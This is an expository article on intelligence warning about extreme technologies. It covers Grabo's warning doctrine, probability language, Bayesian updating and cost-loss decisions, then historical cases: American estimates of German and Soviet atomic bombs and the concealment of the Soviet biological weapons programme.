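# Intelligence assessment of extreme technological threats: engineered pandemics, runaway AI and autonomous weapons

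## How warning intelligence works and why unfinished technologies are hard to warn about

Intelligence assessment of extreme technological threats is the branch of intelligence and defence work that studies technologies that could kill very large numbers of people or escape their makers' control. In 1942 it covered atomic bombs. Today its main subjects are engineered pandemics, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that act outside human direction. Many of these technologies are only partly developed. Analysts try to estimate how likely each threat is, who could cause it and how soon, and to warn governments in time to act.

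In the United States, warning is mainly the job of the Intelligence Community (IC), 18 organisations that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates. Much of the public doctrine on warning is American and dates from the Cold War. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo (2002) traces the discipline to the late 1940s, when officials who remembered Pearl Harbor and feared a Soviet attack came to believe that a war might start without a declaration. Grabo was a government analyst from 1942 to 1980 and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. Nearly all her cases concern states massing troops, so her method needs some adapting before analysts can apply it to laboratories or data centres.

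### From a question to a decision

Work on a threat usually starts with a policymaker's question, such as whether China will enter a war or whether a certain laboratory is making a weapon. Managers turn the question into instructions for collectors, who run agents, intercept communications, photograph sites from orbit and read public documents. Analysts compare the results with what they already know, draft a judgement and debate it with other agencies. The policymaker then receives the judgement and decides whether to act.

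The sequence is rarely that orderly. Analysts find gaps and send collectors out again, and some questions never get asked. Grabo recalls analysts who tried in vain to get a thesis passed up the system until a senior official happened to take an interest in the same subject.

Grabo's main example of the whole chain is the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that their forces would enter Korea if American and United Nations troops crossed the 38th parallel. When President Truman and General MacArthur met at Wake Island on 15 October, both had assessments that intervention was unlikely. American forces detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October and soon had prisoners and unit identifications. On 15 November the interagency committee responsible for judging enemy intentions reached a view that Grabo considers a substantial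 warning, though it could have been stronger and clearer. When the Chinese offensive began on 26 November, nobody had halted the advance towards the Yalu River or prepared defences against an attack.

Warning time is the interval between a usable warning and the harm. In Korea it was about eleven days, and the commanders used none of them. Grabo concludes that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has, and that it has failed if no action follows. The pandemic warnings of the years before 2020 also failed this test. It is a hard standard for analysts, who do not command troops or set budgets. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures. Korea supports that challenge, because the collectors did well, the committee reached a roughly correct judgement late, and MacArthur did not listen.

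A judgement can also become weaker as it passes up to policymakers. Agencies that disagree tend to settle on wording that both sides can accept, such as a statement that enemy forces have a high capability to intervene if necessary. An official reading that statement cannot tell that half the analysts expect an attack. In the crises Grabo reviewed, a minority within each agency often came closest to the truth, and she wanted policymakers to ask for dissents by name. She concedes that the agreed position is right more often than not, perhaps far more often, so a policymaker who hears every minority view will hear many wrong ones.

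### Strategic and tactical warning, capability and intent

Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is forming, early enough to change policy, budgets or defences. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack or event is imminent or has begun. Grabo considered tactical warning the job of the front-line commander or radar operator, while strategic warning could come weeks or months ahead. She admits that the border between them is vague, and asks whether a warning issued on the afternoon of 20 August 1968, hours before Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, would have been strategic or tactical. Proctor (2024), an officer of the Joint Chiefs' intelligence directorate, still found surprisingly little consensus in the intelligence community on what warning is, and found that terms in the literature often contradict one another.

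The distinction between strategic and tactical warning matters more for technologies than for armies because the remedies are slower. A government can put troops on alert in a day, but a new vaccine, export control or treaty takes months or years. A tactical warning of an engineered epidemic arrives when people are already ill. *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003), a paper for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set tactical warning aside and asked what analysts can still contribute if surprise is inevitable.

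Analysts also separate capability, what an adversary could do, from intent, what it plans to do. An old military maxim holds that intelligence should estimate only capability. Grabo traces the maxim to the needs of the field commander, who must prepare for whatever the enemy is able to do. But national leaders want to know what will happen, and they blame their intelligence services when they are not told. Capability can be hard to estimate too. American analysts overestimated Soviet missile forces in the 1950s, and the Chinese force in Manchuria in 1950 was probably at least double most estimates.

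Capability is also evidence of intent. States do not usually pay for a huge build-up of force without expecting to use it, so Grabo treats an extraordinary build-up as often the best single sign that an attack is coming. In the spring of 1944, German commanders could conclude from the build-up across the Channel alone that the Allies meant to invade. This inference depends on the build-up having no other sensible purpose, which is seldom true of technologies with large civilian markets.

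### How analysts build an indicator list

An indicator is an observable event, chosen in advance, that is more likely if the threat is developing than if it is not. Grabo distinguishes it from an "indication", which is a report that such an event has actually happened. If the call-up of reservists is a listed indicator, for example, a report that reservists in one district have received their papers is an indication.

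American agencies began writing such lists around 1948, starting with the steps the Soviet Union might take before a war. Compilers draw on logic and long precedent (any army must move supplies, alert its units and issue an order), on what they know of the country's doctrine, and on how the country behaved in its most recent crisis. They then break each general step into items precise enough for a collector to look for. "Mobilisation of manpower" may become a dozen or more items. An item stays on the list even if nobody expects to observe it, because a collector may get lucky.

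Early indicator lists sorted preparations into long-range, intermediate and short-range, but most lists have since dropped these phases because events did not reliably follow them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May, then waited for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days.

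Grabo is modest about what the lists achieve. Even a great national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the listed items, and collectors will see fewer still. She writes that ticking off items has never produced a warning and never will. She thinks the most useful part may be drafting the list, since it makes analysts work out step by step what the adversary would have to do. Analysts then mainly need to judge how rare each observed activity is. Troop exercises happen every year, but full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to field commanders virtually never happen except in preparation for war.

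Analysts need to treat missing evidence with the same care. If someone has checked the depots and found them quiet, that is evidence against an attack, but hearing nothing about the depots is not evidence if nobody was in a position to look. Grabo warns analysts against writing "we have no evidence that" when the chance of getting the evidence is poor. She also recommends keeping a running chronology, ordered by when events happened rather than when they were reported, because it may reveal connections between events that seemed unrelated. In 1962 one group of analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. Almost until the missiles in Cuba were discovered, neither group connected Moscow's apparent expectation of a Berlin settlement that year with events in Cuba.

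### Probability words and confidence levels

Sherman Kent, who oversaw national estimates at the CIA, discovered that colleagues who had drafted estimates together understood words such as "possible" and "probable" differently. He tried to assign numbers to the words but met resistance. Congress required formal standards for analysis only after the attacks of 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the standards to 2007 and lists later approvals in January 2015 and June 2023.

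The rules themselves are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). An analyst who states a likelihood must take the term from one of two sets:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
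| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

A confidence level rates the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not how probable the event is. An analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely because several good sources agree, or low confidence in the same judgement because it rests on one defector. Because readers easily confuse the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI's directive lists what confidence may rest on, including the quantity and quality of sources and the analyst's grasp of the topic, but it does not define how much of each "high" or "low" confidence requires, so two agencies can use the same label for different things.

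Under two other provisions relevant to rare threats, analysts should weigh alternative explanations, especially where an improbable event could have a large effect, and name the indicators that would change their judgement if detected. The scale is poorly suited to rare threats because it goes no lower than 1%, so it has no separate term for a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The terms also don't convey how serious an event would be. Grabo notes that an even chance that a country will attack means something very different to a policymaker than an even chance that it will finish a road to the border. She adds that merely writing that a nuclear attack "cannot be totally discounted" within some period would alarm any reader in government, whatever the percentage.

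### What one sighting is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In its simplest form, the revised odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the threat is real divided by the chance of seeing it if the threat is not real. Zlotnick took part in tests of this formula on warning problems as a CIA analyst, and he describes them in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. In his account, evidence matters only to the extent that it is more likely under one hypothesis than another.

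Suppose that 1% of suspicious programmes are real threats. This is the base rate, the probability that a programme is a real threat before any new evidence. Suppose also that an indicator appears in 80% of real threats and 5% of harmless programmes. Out of 10,000 programmes, 100 are real threats and 9,900 are harmless. The indicator appears in 80 of the real threats and 495 of the harmless programmes, 575 in all, so the probability that a programme with the indicator is a real threat is 80/575, or about 14%. The same calculation in odds multiplies 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio of 16 (80% divided by 5%) to give 16 to 99.

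An indicator that catches four in five real cases and wrongly flags only 5% of harmless programmes still produces six false alarms for every true one, because harmless programmes are so numerous. Many people expect a much higher share of the alarms to be true.

Now a second indicator appears, equally good and independent of the first. It multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256:99, which is a probability of about 72%. In Directive 203's terms, the threat has gone from "almost no chance" to "very unlikely" to "likely". An official who saw only the "very unlikely" report might well put it aside, even though the probability had already risen fourteenfold.

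That result depends largely on the two reports being independent. If the second report comes from the same source as the first, by another route, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 14%. Partial dependence is harder to spot. Zlotnick imagines a large state that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, propaganda and military alerts have convinced the analyst that only two explanations remain, invasion or extreme pressure short of invasion. Troop movements are almost as likely under the second as under the first, so a sighting that seems like strong evidence in hindsight has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely shifts the odds.

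Another difficulty is that analysts judge doubtful reports by what they already believe. An analyst who thinks it absurd that Moscow would ship missiles to Cuba will also doubt the refugees who claim to have seen them, even though their reports should correct his opinion. Evidence also goes out of date, so a government's assurance in January is a poor guide to its policy in June.

The method has some historical support. Grabo reports that a later study applied it to the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis. In mid-September 1962 the odds were more than 3 to 1 against strategic missiles in Cuba. By about 7 October the odds were roughly even, and American analysts found the missiles about a week later. In a similar reconstruction for Korea, the odds by mid-November 1950 were 3 to 1 in favour of a major Chinese intervention. Grabo is wary of both results, because a researcher who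 already knows the outcome tends to leave out the irrelevant and spurious reports that analysts had to sort through at the time. She thinks the method helps mainly by making people examine each item of evidence and expose their disagreements, and that it hardly matters whether the answer is 65% or 75%.

### When a probability is high enough to act on

To act on a probability, an official also needs to know what a precaution would cost and how much loss it would prevent. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains a simple rule from weather forecasting with the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a possible hurricane. The governor should evacuate if p × L exceeds C, where p is the probability that the hurricane hits, L is the loss that evacuation would prevent, and C is the cost of evacuating. This is the same as p exceeding C/L, so if evacuation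 costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the 14% threat would do $100 billion of damage, and that a $1 billion stockpile of medicines would halve it. Before any sighting, the stockpile's expected saving was 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so it was not worth buying. After one sighting, the expected saving is about $7 billion, so it is. Closing down a whole industry might cost $40 billion and prevent $90 billion of damage. At 14%, the expected saving from closure is about $12.5 billion, far below the cost. At 72%, it is about $65 billion, which makes closure worth the cost.

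So the same report can justify a stockpile but not a shutdown, and officials can act before settling whether the threat is "real". Grabo likewise found from experience that policymakers welcome early and shaky warnings when they can respond with a small step, such as a diplomatic approach, and resist them when the response means calling up reservists or reversing a recent policy. One of the smallest steps is to look harder for the second indicator, if the warning time allows it.

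A yes-or-no forecast loses much of the value that a probability can provide. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of forecast of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014: a single detailed run of the weather model, which gives a yes or no, and a set of many runs, which gives a probability. For users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss, the single forecast was no more useful than long-run rainfall averages. Precautions against extreme threats are almost always very cheap relative to the loss, so an intelligence service that reports only when it is ready to say "yes" serves users facing those threats worst.

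Weather forecasters, unlike warning analysts, can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed. An agency that puts a 14% probability on a new kind of weapon may wait decades to learn whether the events it rates at 14% happen 14% of the time.

### What changes when the technology is unfinished

The calculation above assumed a base rate of 1%, but a technology nobody has yet used has no record from which to estimate one. If the true figure is 0.1%, the first sighting raises the probability only to about 1.6%, and if it is 5%, to about 46%. Two competent analysts who agree about everything they have seen can therefore give a minister probabilities almost thirty times apart, and neither can show the other to be wrong. The 80% and 5% used in the earlier calculation are also guesses, because there is no previous case to learn from. Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace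 evidence of how a country had behaved in a real crisis, and American analysts learned much of what they knew about Soviet mobilisation from the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

There may also be no finished weapon to find. Satellites can photograph tanks and defectors can describe missiles, but a weapon in development consists of designs, skills, partly successful experiments and equipment orders, and even its builders may not know whether it will work. Estimating its capability therefore means forecasting the outcome of research. Intent can be just as unformed, and some threats involve no intent at all. Grabo's five questions for assessing a gathering crisis are whether the leadership is committed to its objective, whether force could achieve it, whether the means exist, whether the other options have run out and whether the risk is tolerable. All five assume that someone is deciding whether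 to attack, so they are of little use for warning about a laboratory leak or an AI system that does harm nobody ordered.

Much of the work is dual-use, meaning it serves both peaceful and hostile purposes, so possession alone does not show intent. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a pathogen. In the worked example, dual use would raise the rate at which the indicator appears in harmless cases. Suppose that 80% of weapons programmes have a high-security laboratory, but so do 60% of legitimate ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.33, and finding such a laboratory raises the probability that a programme is for weapons from 1% to 1.3%. An analyst could collect a dozen such signs, many of them dependent on one another, and learn very little. A step with no civilian purpose, comparable to releasing nuclear weapons to field commanders, is more informative, but such steps are rare, and in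 many fields they come late or not at all.

Cold War intelligence agencies targeted foreign ministries and armies, but private firms hold much of the evidence about biotechnology and AI. A company that makes DNA to order knows who ordered which sequence, a cloud provider knows who is renting large amounts of computing power, and an AI developer knows what its newest model did in tests. Intelligence agencies learn these things if the firm volunteers them, if the law requires the firm to report them, or if somebody leaks them. The firm may also not recognise what it has, because one odd order means little to sales staff who cannot see the rest of the intelligence.

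When the firm or laboratory is American, the law limits what the IC can do about the gap. The National Security Act of 1947 gives the CIA no police powers and no role in internal security. Executive Order 12333, signed in 1981, restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about American citizens, permanent residents and companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before agencies wiretap someone inside the country for foreign intelligence. Most domestic work falls to the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which is both a police force and a member of the IC. These limits protect citizens from spying by their own government, and few people in the field want to abolish them. But an agency that follows a suspicious purchase through a foreign port may lose track of it if the buyer is in the United States. Analytic standards can differ too. Directive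 203 does not apply to purely law-enforcement information, so a police file on a dangerous laboratory need not contain a probability, a confidence level or an alternative explanation.

If a government heeds a warning and prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm. Grabo discusses the American threat to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The attack never came because Moscow withdrew the missiles, but in her view Moscow had been right to think an attack likely. Analysts also learn less from a crisis that fades, since they can never be sure which of the moves they saw were preparations for war. Zlotnick found a related difficulty in the statements President Kennedy made in 1962 to keep missiles out of Cuba. An analyst who treated those statements as a sign that missiles were coming would raise his estimate, even though Kennedy made them to reduce the chance. A published warning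 about a technology can also change the risk it describes, since it may lead a laboratory to tighten its rules or give a hostile group an idea.

### The worry that attention inflates rare threats

Some officials and analysts object to studying rare dangers at all, because they think it exaggerates those dangers and takes people away from likelier ones. The worked example gives them some support. An office that watches 100 unrelated threats, one of them real, with an indicator as good as the one above should expect about five false alarms and less than one true alarm, and after a few rounds of this its readers stop reading its warnings.

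The cost-loss rule can make matters worse. If the imagined loss is $10 trillion and the precaution costs $1 billion, the rule recommends action at any probability above 0.01%. Nobody can tell a 0.01% threat from a 0.001% threat on the evidence usually available, so the decision depends on how large a disaster the analyst imagines, and anyone with a budget to defend has a reason to imagine a large one.

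Grabo describes a case of threat inflation. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia took Washington by surprise, the officials who had been least receptive to the signs became the most worried that Romania would be next. A senior intelligence official argued that the mistake over Czechoslovakia had been the failure to take a worst-case view, and that analysts must now take one. The concern lasted a long time, even though there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border, and warning specialists sometimes tried to calm people down.

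She nonetheless thought analysts usually erred in the other direction. They fear being wrong, and their superiors forgive a missed event more readily than a false alarm, because the analyst can always say there was too little evidence. When she asked a capable supervisor why the IC had not called the invasion of Czechoslovakia even probable, he answered that people were afraid of being wrong. Most professional warning analysts, however, would by her account rather give the government several false alarms than miss the real attack.

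Her evidence comes from one setting, in which a small number of known adversaries massed visible forces and sceptical officials asked for proof. We can infer little from it about how analysts behave when the threat is new, the evidence is thin and the public is already frightened. Even so, an agency can guard against both errors, with a different remedy for each. It can counter timidity by reporting a probability early and letting the policymaker set the threshold for acting. To counter inflation, it can count analysts' time among the resources that acting on a warning uses, and decide at the outset what observation, or what long silence from a well-placed source, would justify dropping the threat from the list.

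## Estimating the German and Soviet atomic bombs, 1942 to 1949

Between 1942 and 1949 American officials twice had to estimate how soon a rival would have an atomic bomb. They feared a German bomb, though Germany was not close to building one. In September 1949 they still thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in 1953, although it had tested one three weeks earlier. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, treats the two estimates as one continuous effort, often involving the same people, and asks why it did so much worse the second time.

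### The fear of a German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was at first based on almost no intelligence. Germany had been the centre of world science for decades, its researchers had discovered many of the principles of atomic energy, and nobody doubted that Hitler would pay for such a weapon. According to HistoryNet, the Germans had started uranium research two years before the Americans. They had also quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need. American scientists estimated the German lead at six months to two years. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no reports of German progress, so he assumed that the Germans could do whatever the Americans could and had started earlier.

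This fear was reasonable in 1942, when the German and American programs were at a similar stage. But that year the Germans decided that a bomb was too big a project for the war and kept to modest research on reactors, while the Americans moved to full production. The Allies saw signs of the German decision only gradually, over 1943 and 1944, so they continued to fear a German bomb after Germany had given up on building one.

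American scientists first tried to follow German research through their own contacts in Europe but learned little. The existing intelligence services lacked people who understood the physics. In 1943 the Army's chief of staff orally ordered Brigadier General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), to take over all atomic intelligence.

### What the Alsos mission found

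Groves relied mainly on the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe. Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, a counter-intelligence officer, led the mission, which reached Italy in December 1943 with four scientists. The front stalled south of Rome, and Pash decided to send one scientist home because there were so few people to question. He entered Rome on 5 June 1944 and found the physicist Edoardo Amaldi the same day, but for two weeks his team had nobody there with the training to question him properly. Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher who worked for the wartime spy service and had taught himself some quantum theory, did the interviews. Amaldi and his colleague Gian Carlo Wick had no direct knowledge of a German bomb, but according to the Nuclear Museum they suspected the Germans would need at least a decade to build one.

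The mission gained a scientific chief for France, Samuel Goudsmit, who chose the targets and judged the sources while Pash's soldiers made the captures. Goudsmit was a Dutch-born nuclear physicist who spoke French and German and knew many of the men he was looking for. He knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal it if the Germans caught him. By the end of August 1944 the mission had 33 scientists and seven operations officers.

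On 25 November Pash's men entered Strasbourg, where the Germans had set up a physics laboratory. They found several of the physicists hiding in a hospital, dressed as staff and unwilling to talk. Goudsmit arrived on 3 December and went through the papers. The useful ones were unclassified letters and memos between colleagues, full of gossip and first names, and only a physicist could have seen what they meant. In August 1944 the Germans had only recently begun work on a reactor. They had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in December 1942, nor separated any significant amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb. Goudsmit judged that they were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

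General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, whether the Allies should speed up their attack and accept heavier casualties to finish the war before a German bomb was ready. Based on this finding, Bush answered that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he needed them.

Groves was more guarded, writing in March 1945 only that the papers tended to confirm that the Germans were behind. He had resisted the same conclusion a year earlier. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had decided that the German project was making no real progress, because it could easily track the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no attempt to build industrial plants. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but objected that the evidence was indirect and negative, and that reports of ample German raw material still needed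 explaining. He had good reason to keep investigating an unlikely threat when the possible loss was so large. But the lack of signs was stronger evidence than he allowed, because the British had a spy in German scientific publishing and an effort on the American scale would have been very hard to hide.

### Dates for the first Soviet bomb

After Strasbourg, the Alsos mission stayed in Europe, now mainly to keep German uranium and physicists out of Soviet hands. When the war ended, the government disbanded Groves's intelligence team and divided its work among several agencies. A Nuclear Energy Group became responsible for estimating the first Soviet bomb. The group was in the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which became part of the new CIA in 1947. Most of the estimates below come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article by a member of the CIA's history staff.

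| Date of report | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method of making bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

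The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The most probable date in the American estimates was nearly four years too late, and even the earliest date was ten months too late. The CIA's 1948 memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, had called mid-1950 only "remotely possible". The July 1949 estimate came from the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), so several agencies shared the mistake. The British expected a bomb by January 1951. War on the Rocks reports that Groves predicted it would take 20 years and that Truman thought the Soviets would never build one.

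The estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb became less accurate as analysts revised them. The October 1946 paper, by its own description "at best educated guesswork", gave a range that began only four months after the first Soviet test, in August 1949. Over the next two years, analysts came to consider 1953 increasingly likely.

Giving two dates also made the failure easier to explain away. In October 1949 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest date. The chairman then read out the later date, which the estimate had given as the most probable.

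### Why the estimate was late

The analysts had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but Soviet secrecy soon made that impossible. So they studied what the programme would need, starting with uranium. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was more than 50% uranium, while some Soviet ore held 1 or 2%. Washington and London bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment, and the analysts believed this was slowing the Soviet programme. But their figures for Soviet ore came from prewar geological surveys, which had missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946.

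A source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, supplied evidence that the figures were wrong. In January 1947 he reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, while the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Wartime aerial photographs supported his production figures. In July 1947 three rail cars of the calcium left for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where a German team was making uranium, according to an earlier report from a returning German physicist. CIA tests on samples confirmed that the calcium was suitable for uranium production.

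Analysts calculated that this much calcium could yield 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The June 1947 report noted that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but rejected this because known Soviet uranium reserves, some 2,700 tons in all, could not support such a project. It concluded that the Soviets probably had enough metal for only a very small pilot reactor. Yet even at 60 tons a month those reserves would have lasted nearly four years, so they limited the size of a Soviet arsenal more than the date of the first bomb. The CIA came close to this view in July 1948, when it raised its estimate of Soviet ore, and therefore of the number of bombs it expected by 1955, but left the most probable date of the first bomb at mid-1953.

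The analysts used the American timetable to estimate when the Soviets would test a bomb. The June 1947 report assumed that the Soviets were where the Americans had been in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, which gave a date of January 1950 for the Soviets. Steury criticises this method because it ignored the advantages of going second: published American reports, captured German scientists, espionage, and the certainty that a bomb could work. That is fair, but the estimate missed the actual test by only about four months, and the analysts never produced a better one. They presented January 1950 as the worst case and then moved away from it because they believed the Soviets were short of uranium.

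ORE also thought the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. The CIA still held that view in a July 1950 estimate, months after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed them bomb secrets. Other officials had known about the spying for years. In 1943, before he led Alsos, Pash had found that members of the atomic laboratory at Berkeley were passing secrets to a Communist Party official who met Soviet diplomats. Groves's security staff and the Federal Bureau of Investigation followed similar cases across the country. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Moving the mid-1953 estimate two years earlier still puts it almost two years after the actual test, so espionage explains only part of the error.

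Scientific reputation pushed the two estimates in opposite directions. Many American scientists considered German scientists at least their equals, while many officials and younger bomb scientists thought Soviet science was backward. Houghton shows that they also used the German failure as evidence about the Soviets. Groves reasoned that if industrial Germany could not build a bomb, the Soviet Union was decades away. Others blamed dictatorship for the German failure and expected it to hold back Soviet physicists too. Germany had never made a full attempt to build a bomb, so its failure was poor evidence for either argument.

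### Would more scientists have helped?

Hiring more scientists is a natural remedy, but the CIA did not set up an Office of Scientific Intelligence until January 1949, too late to affect the estimate. The Soviet bomb had received little attention. Of about 80 estimates that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949, none dealt only with it, because Berlin and the Italian elections took priority. In January 1949 a task force reporting to Congress also criticised the weak and sometimes hostile relations between the CIA, the armed forces, the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over the American bomb programme. The Commission held much of the knowledge analysts needed to interpret Soviet purchases.

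The analysts who got the date wrong were nuclear physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed their July 1948 estimate and agreed with it. They also had the technical skill to use the Bitterfeld evidence, since they had worked out the figure of 60 tons a month. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that people trained on hard data may not have known what to do with a secret source, and so trusted the geology.

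It is impossible to know whether a larger staff would have improved the estimate. More people might have given the subject more time, but they would probably have reached the same date if they had trusted the same surveys. Goudsmit's training was decisive at Strasbourg because he could apply it to the Germans' own letters. The analysts in Washington had two sets of figures that could not both be right, and they needed someone to insist that they find out which was wrong.

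### Radioactive dust over the Pacific

The United States detected the first Soviet test with a system that few people had expected to need so soon. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had pressed for a way to detect foreign tests and so avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the Army Air Forces. An interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, a year before the earliest date in the estimates. If its builders had planned around mid-1953, they might have missed the test.

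Its aircraft carried filters to catch radioactive debris. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians checking its filters with a Geiger counter found traces of radioactivity. This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. These false alarms did little harm because an alert led only to more flights and laboratory work, which were cheap enough to repeat.

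More aircraft collected samples, and the Los Alamos laboratory and a private firm, Tracerlab, analysed them. The British flew planes north of Scotland after an American tip, and the US Navy tested rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. The Air Force's analysts concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August.

News of the Soviet test did not reach everyone who needed it. In a report later published by Foreign Policy, Hillenkoetter told Truman on 9 September of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific. Eleven days later his own analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test to the public on 23 September in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R* (1949).

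The filters detected the test only after it happened, but this still gave Washington strategic warning of the arsenal that followed. According to Burr, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. Washington therefore had more than two years before the Soviets had even a small arsenal. In April 1950 officials used some of that time to propose a very large increase in military spending.

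### Counting uranium, heavy water and calcium

Building an atomic bomb in the 1940s required tons of uranium and large plants, which analysts could count, though the counts could mislead. Dual-use biology has no such bottlenecks, but advanced chips and electricity may be bottlenecks for AI.

The Alsos mission learned in Brussels that a Belgian mining firm had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany during the occupation. Before the war the Germans had bought less than a ton a month. Because a bomb needs uranium, an analyst with only that figure would have inferred a huge bomb programme, but Germany had no such programme.

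Analysts can also count the wrong material. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs either heavy water or very pure graphite. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the CIA knew that the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale but not that they had chosen graphite. The heavy-water figures were accurate but of little use for estimating when the first bomb would be ready.

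The calcium was better evidence than either, because it had one plausible use and a known destination. The surveys gave a maximum for Soviet uranium only if the geologists had found all the ore, and the calcium shipments suggested a minimum unless the Soviets were hoarding calcium. If the shipments implied more uranium than the surveys allowed, the surveys were more likely to be wrong, because they dated from before the war and covered a country the analysts could not visit.

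## Biological weapons programmes missed in the Soviet Union and imagined in Iraq

Biological weapons programmes need no scarce material like uranium, only microbes, trained people and equipment that vaccine makers also use. American intelligence badly underestimated the programme that the Soviet Union ran after 1972. In 2002 it judged with high confidence that Iraq had an active programme, but that programme had ended years earlier.

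### How Biopreparat hid inside civilian research

The United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, which Moscow opposed until 1971. The two superpowers then negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The convention bans developing and producing such weapons but allows research for medicine and defence, and it did not set up an inspectorate.

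The Soviet Union continued to develop biological weapons after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the defence ministry had five microbiological sites of its own. Nearly 50 more institutes and plants worked on weapons under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, which was presented as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), a small directorate of the General Staff ran the military part of the programme, and a Military Industrial Commission oversaw all of it.

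This cover was easy to maintain because real vaccine institutes also keep dangerous microbes, employ microbiologists and control who comes in. Satellite photographs of the buildings cannot show what the people inside intend. Even senior staff might not know about the whole programme. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, later told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work broke the treaty.

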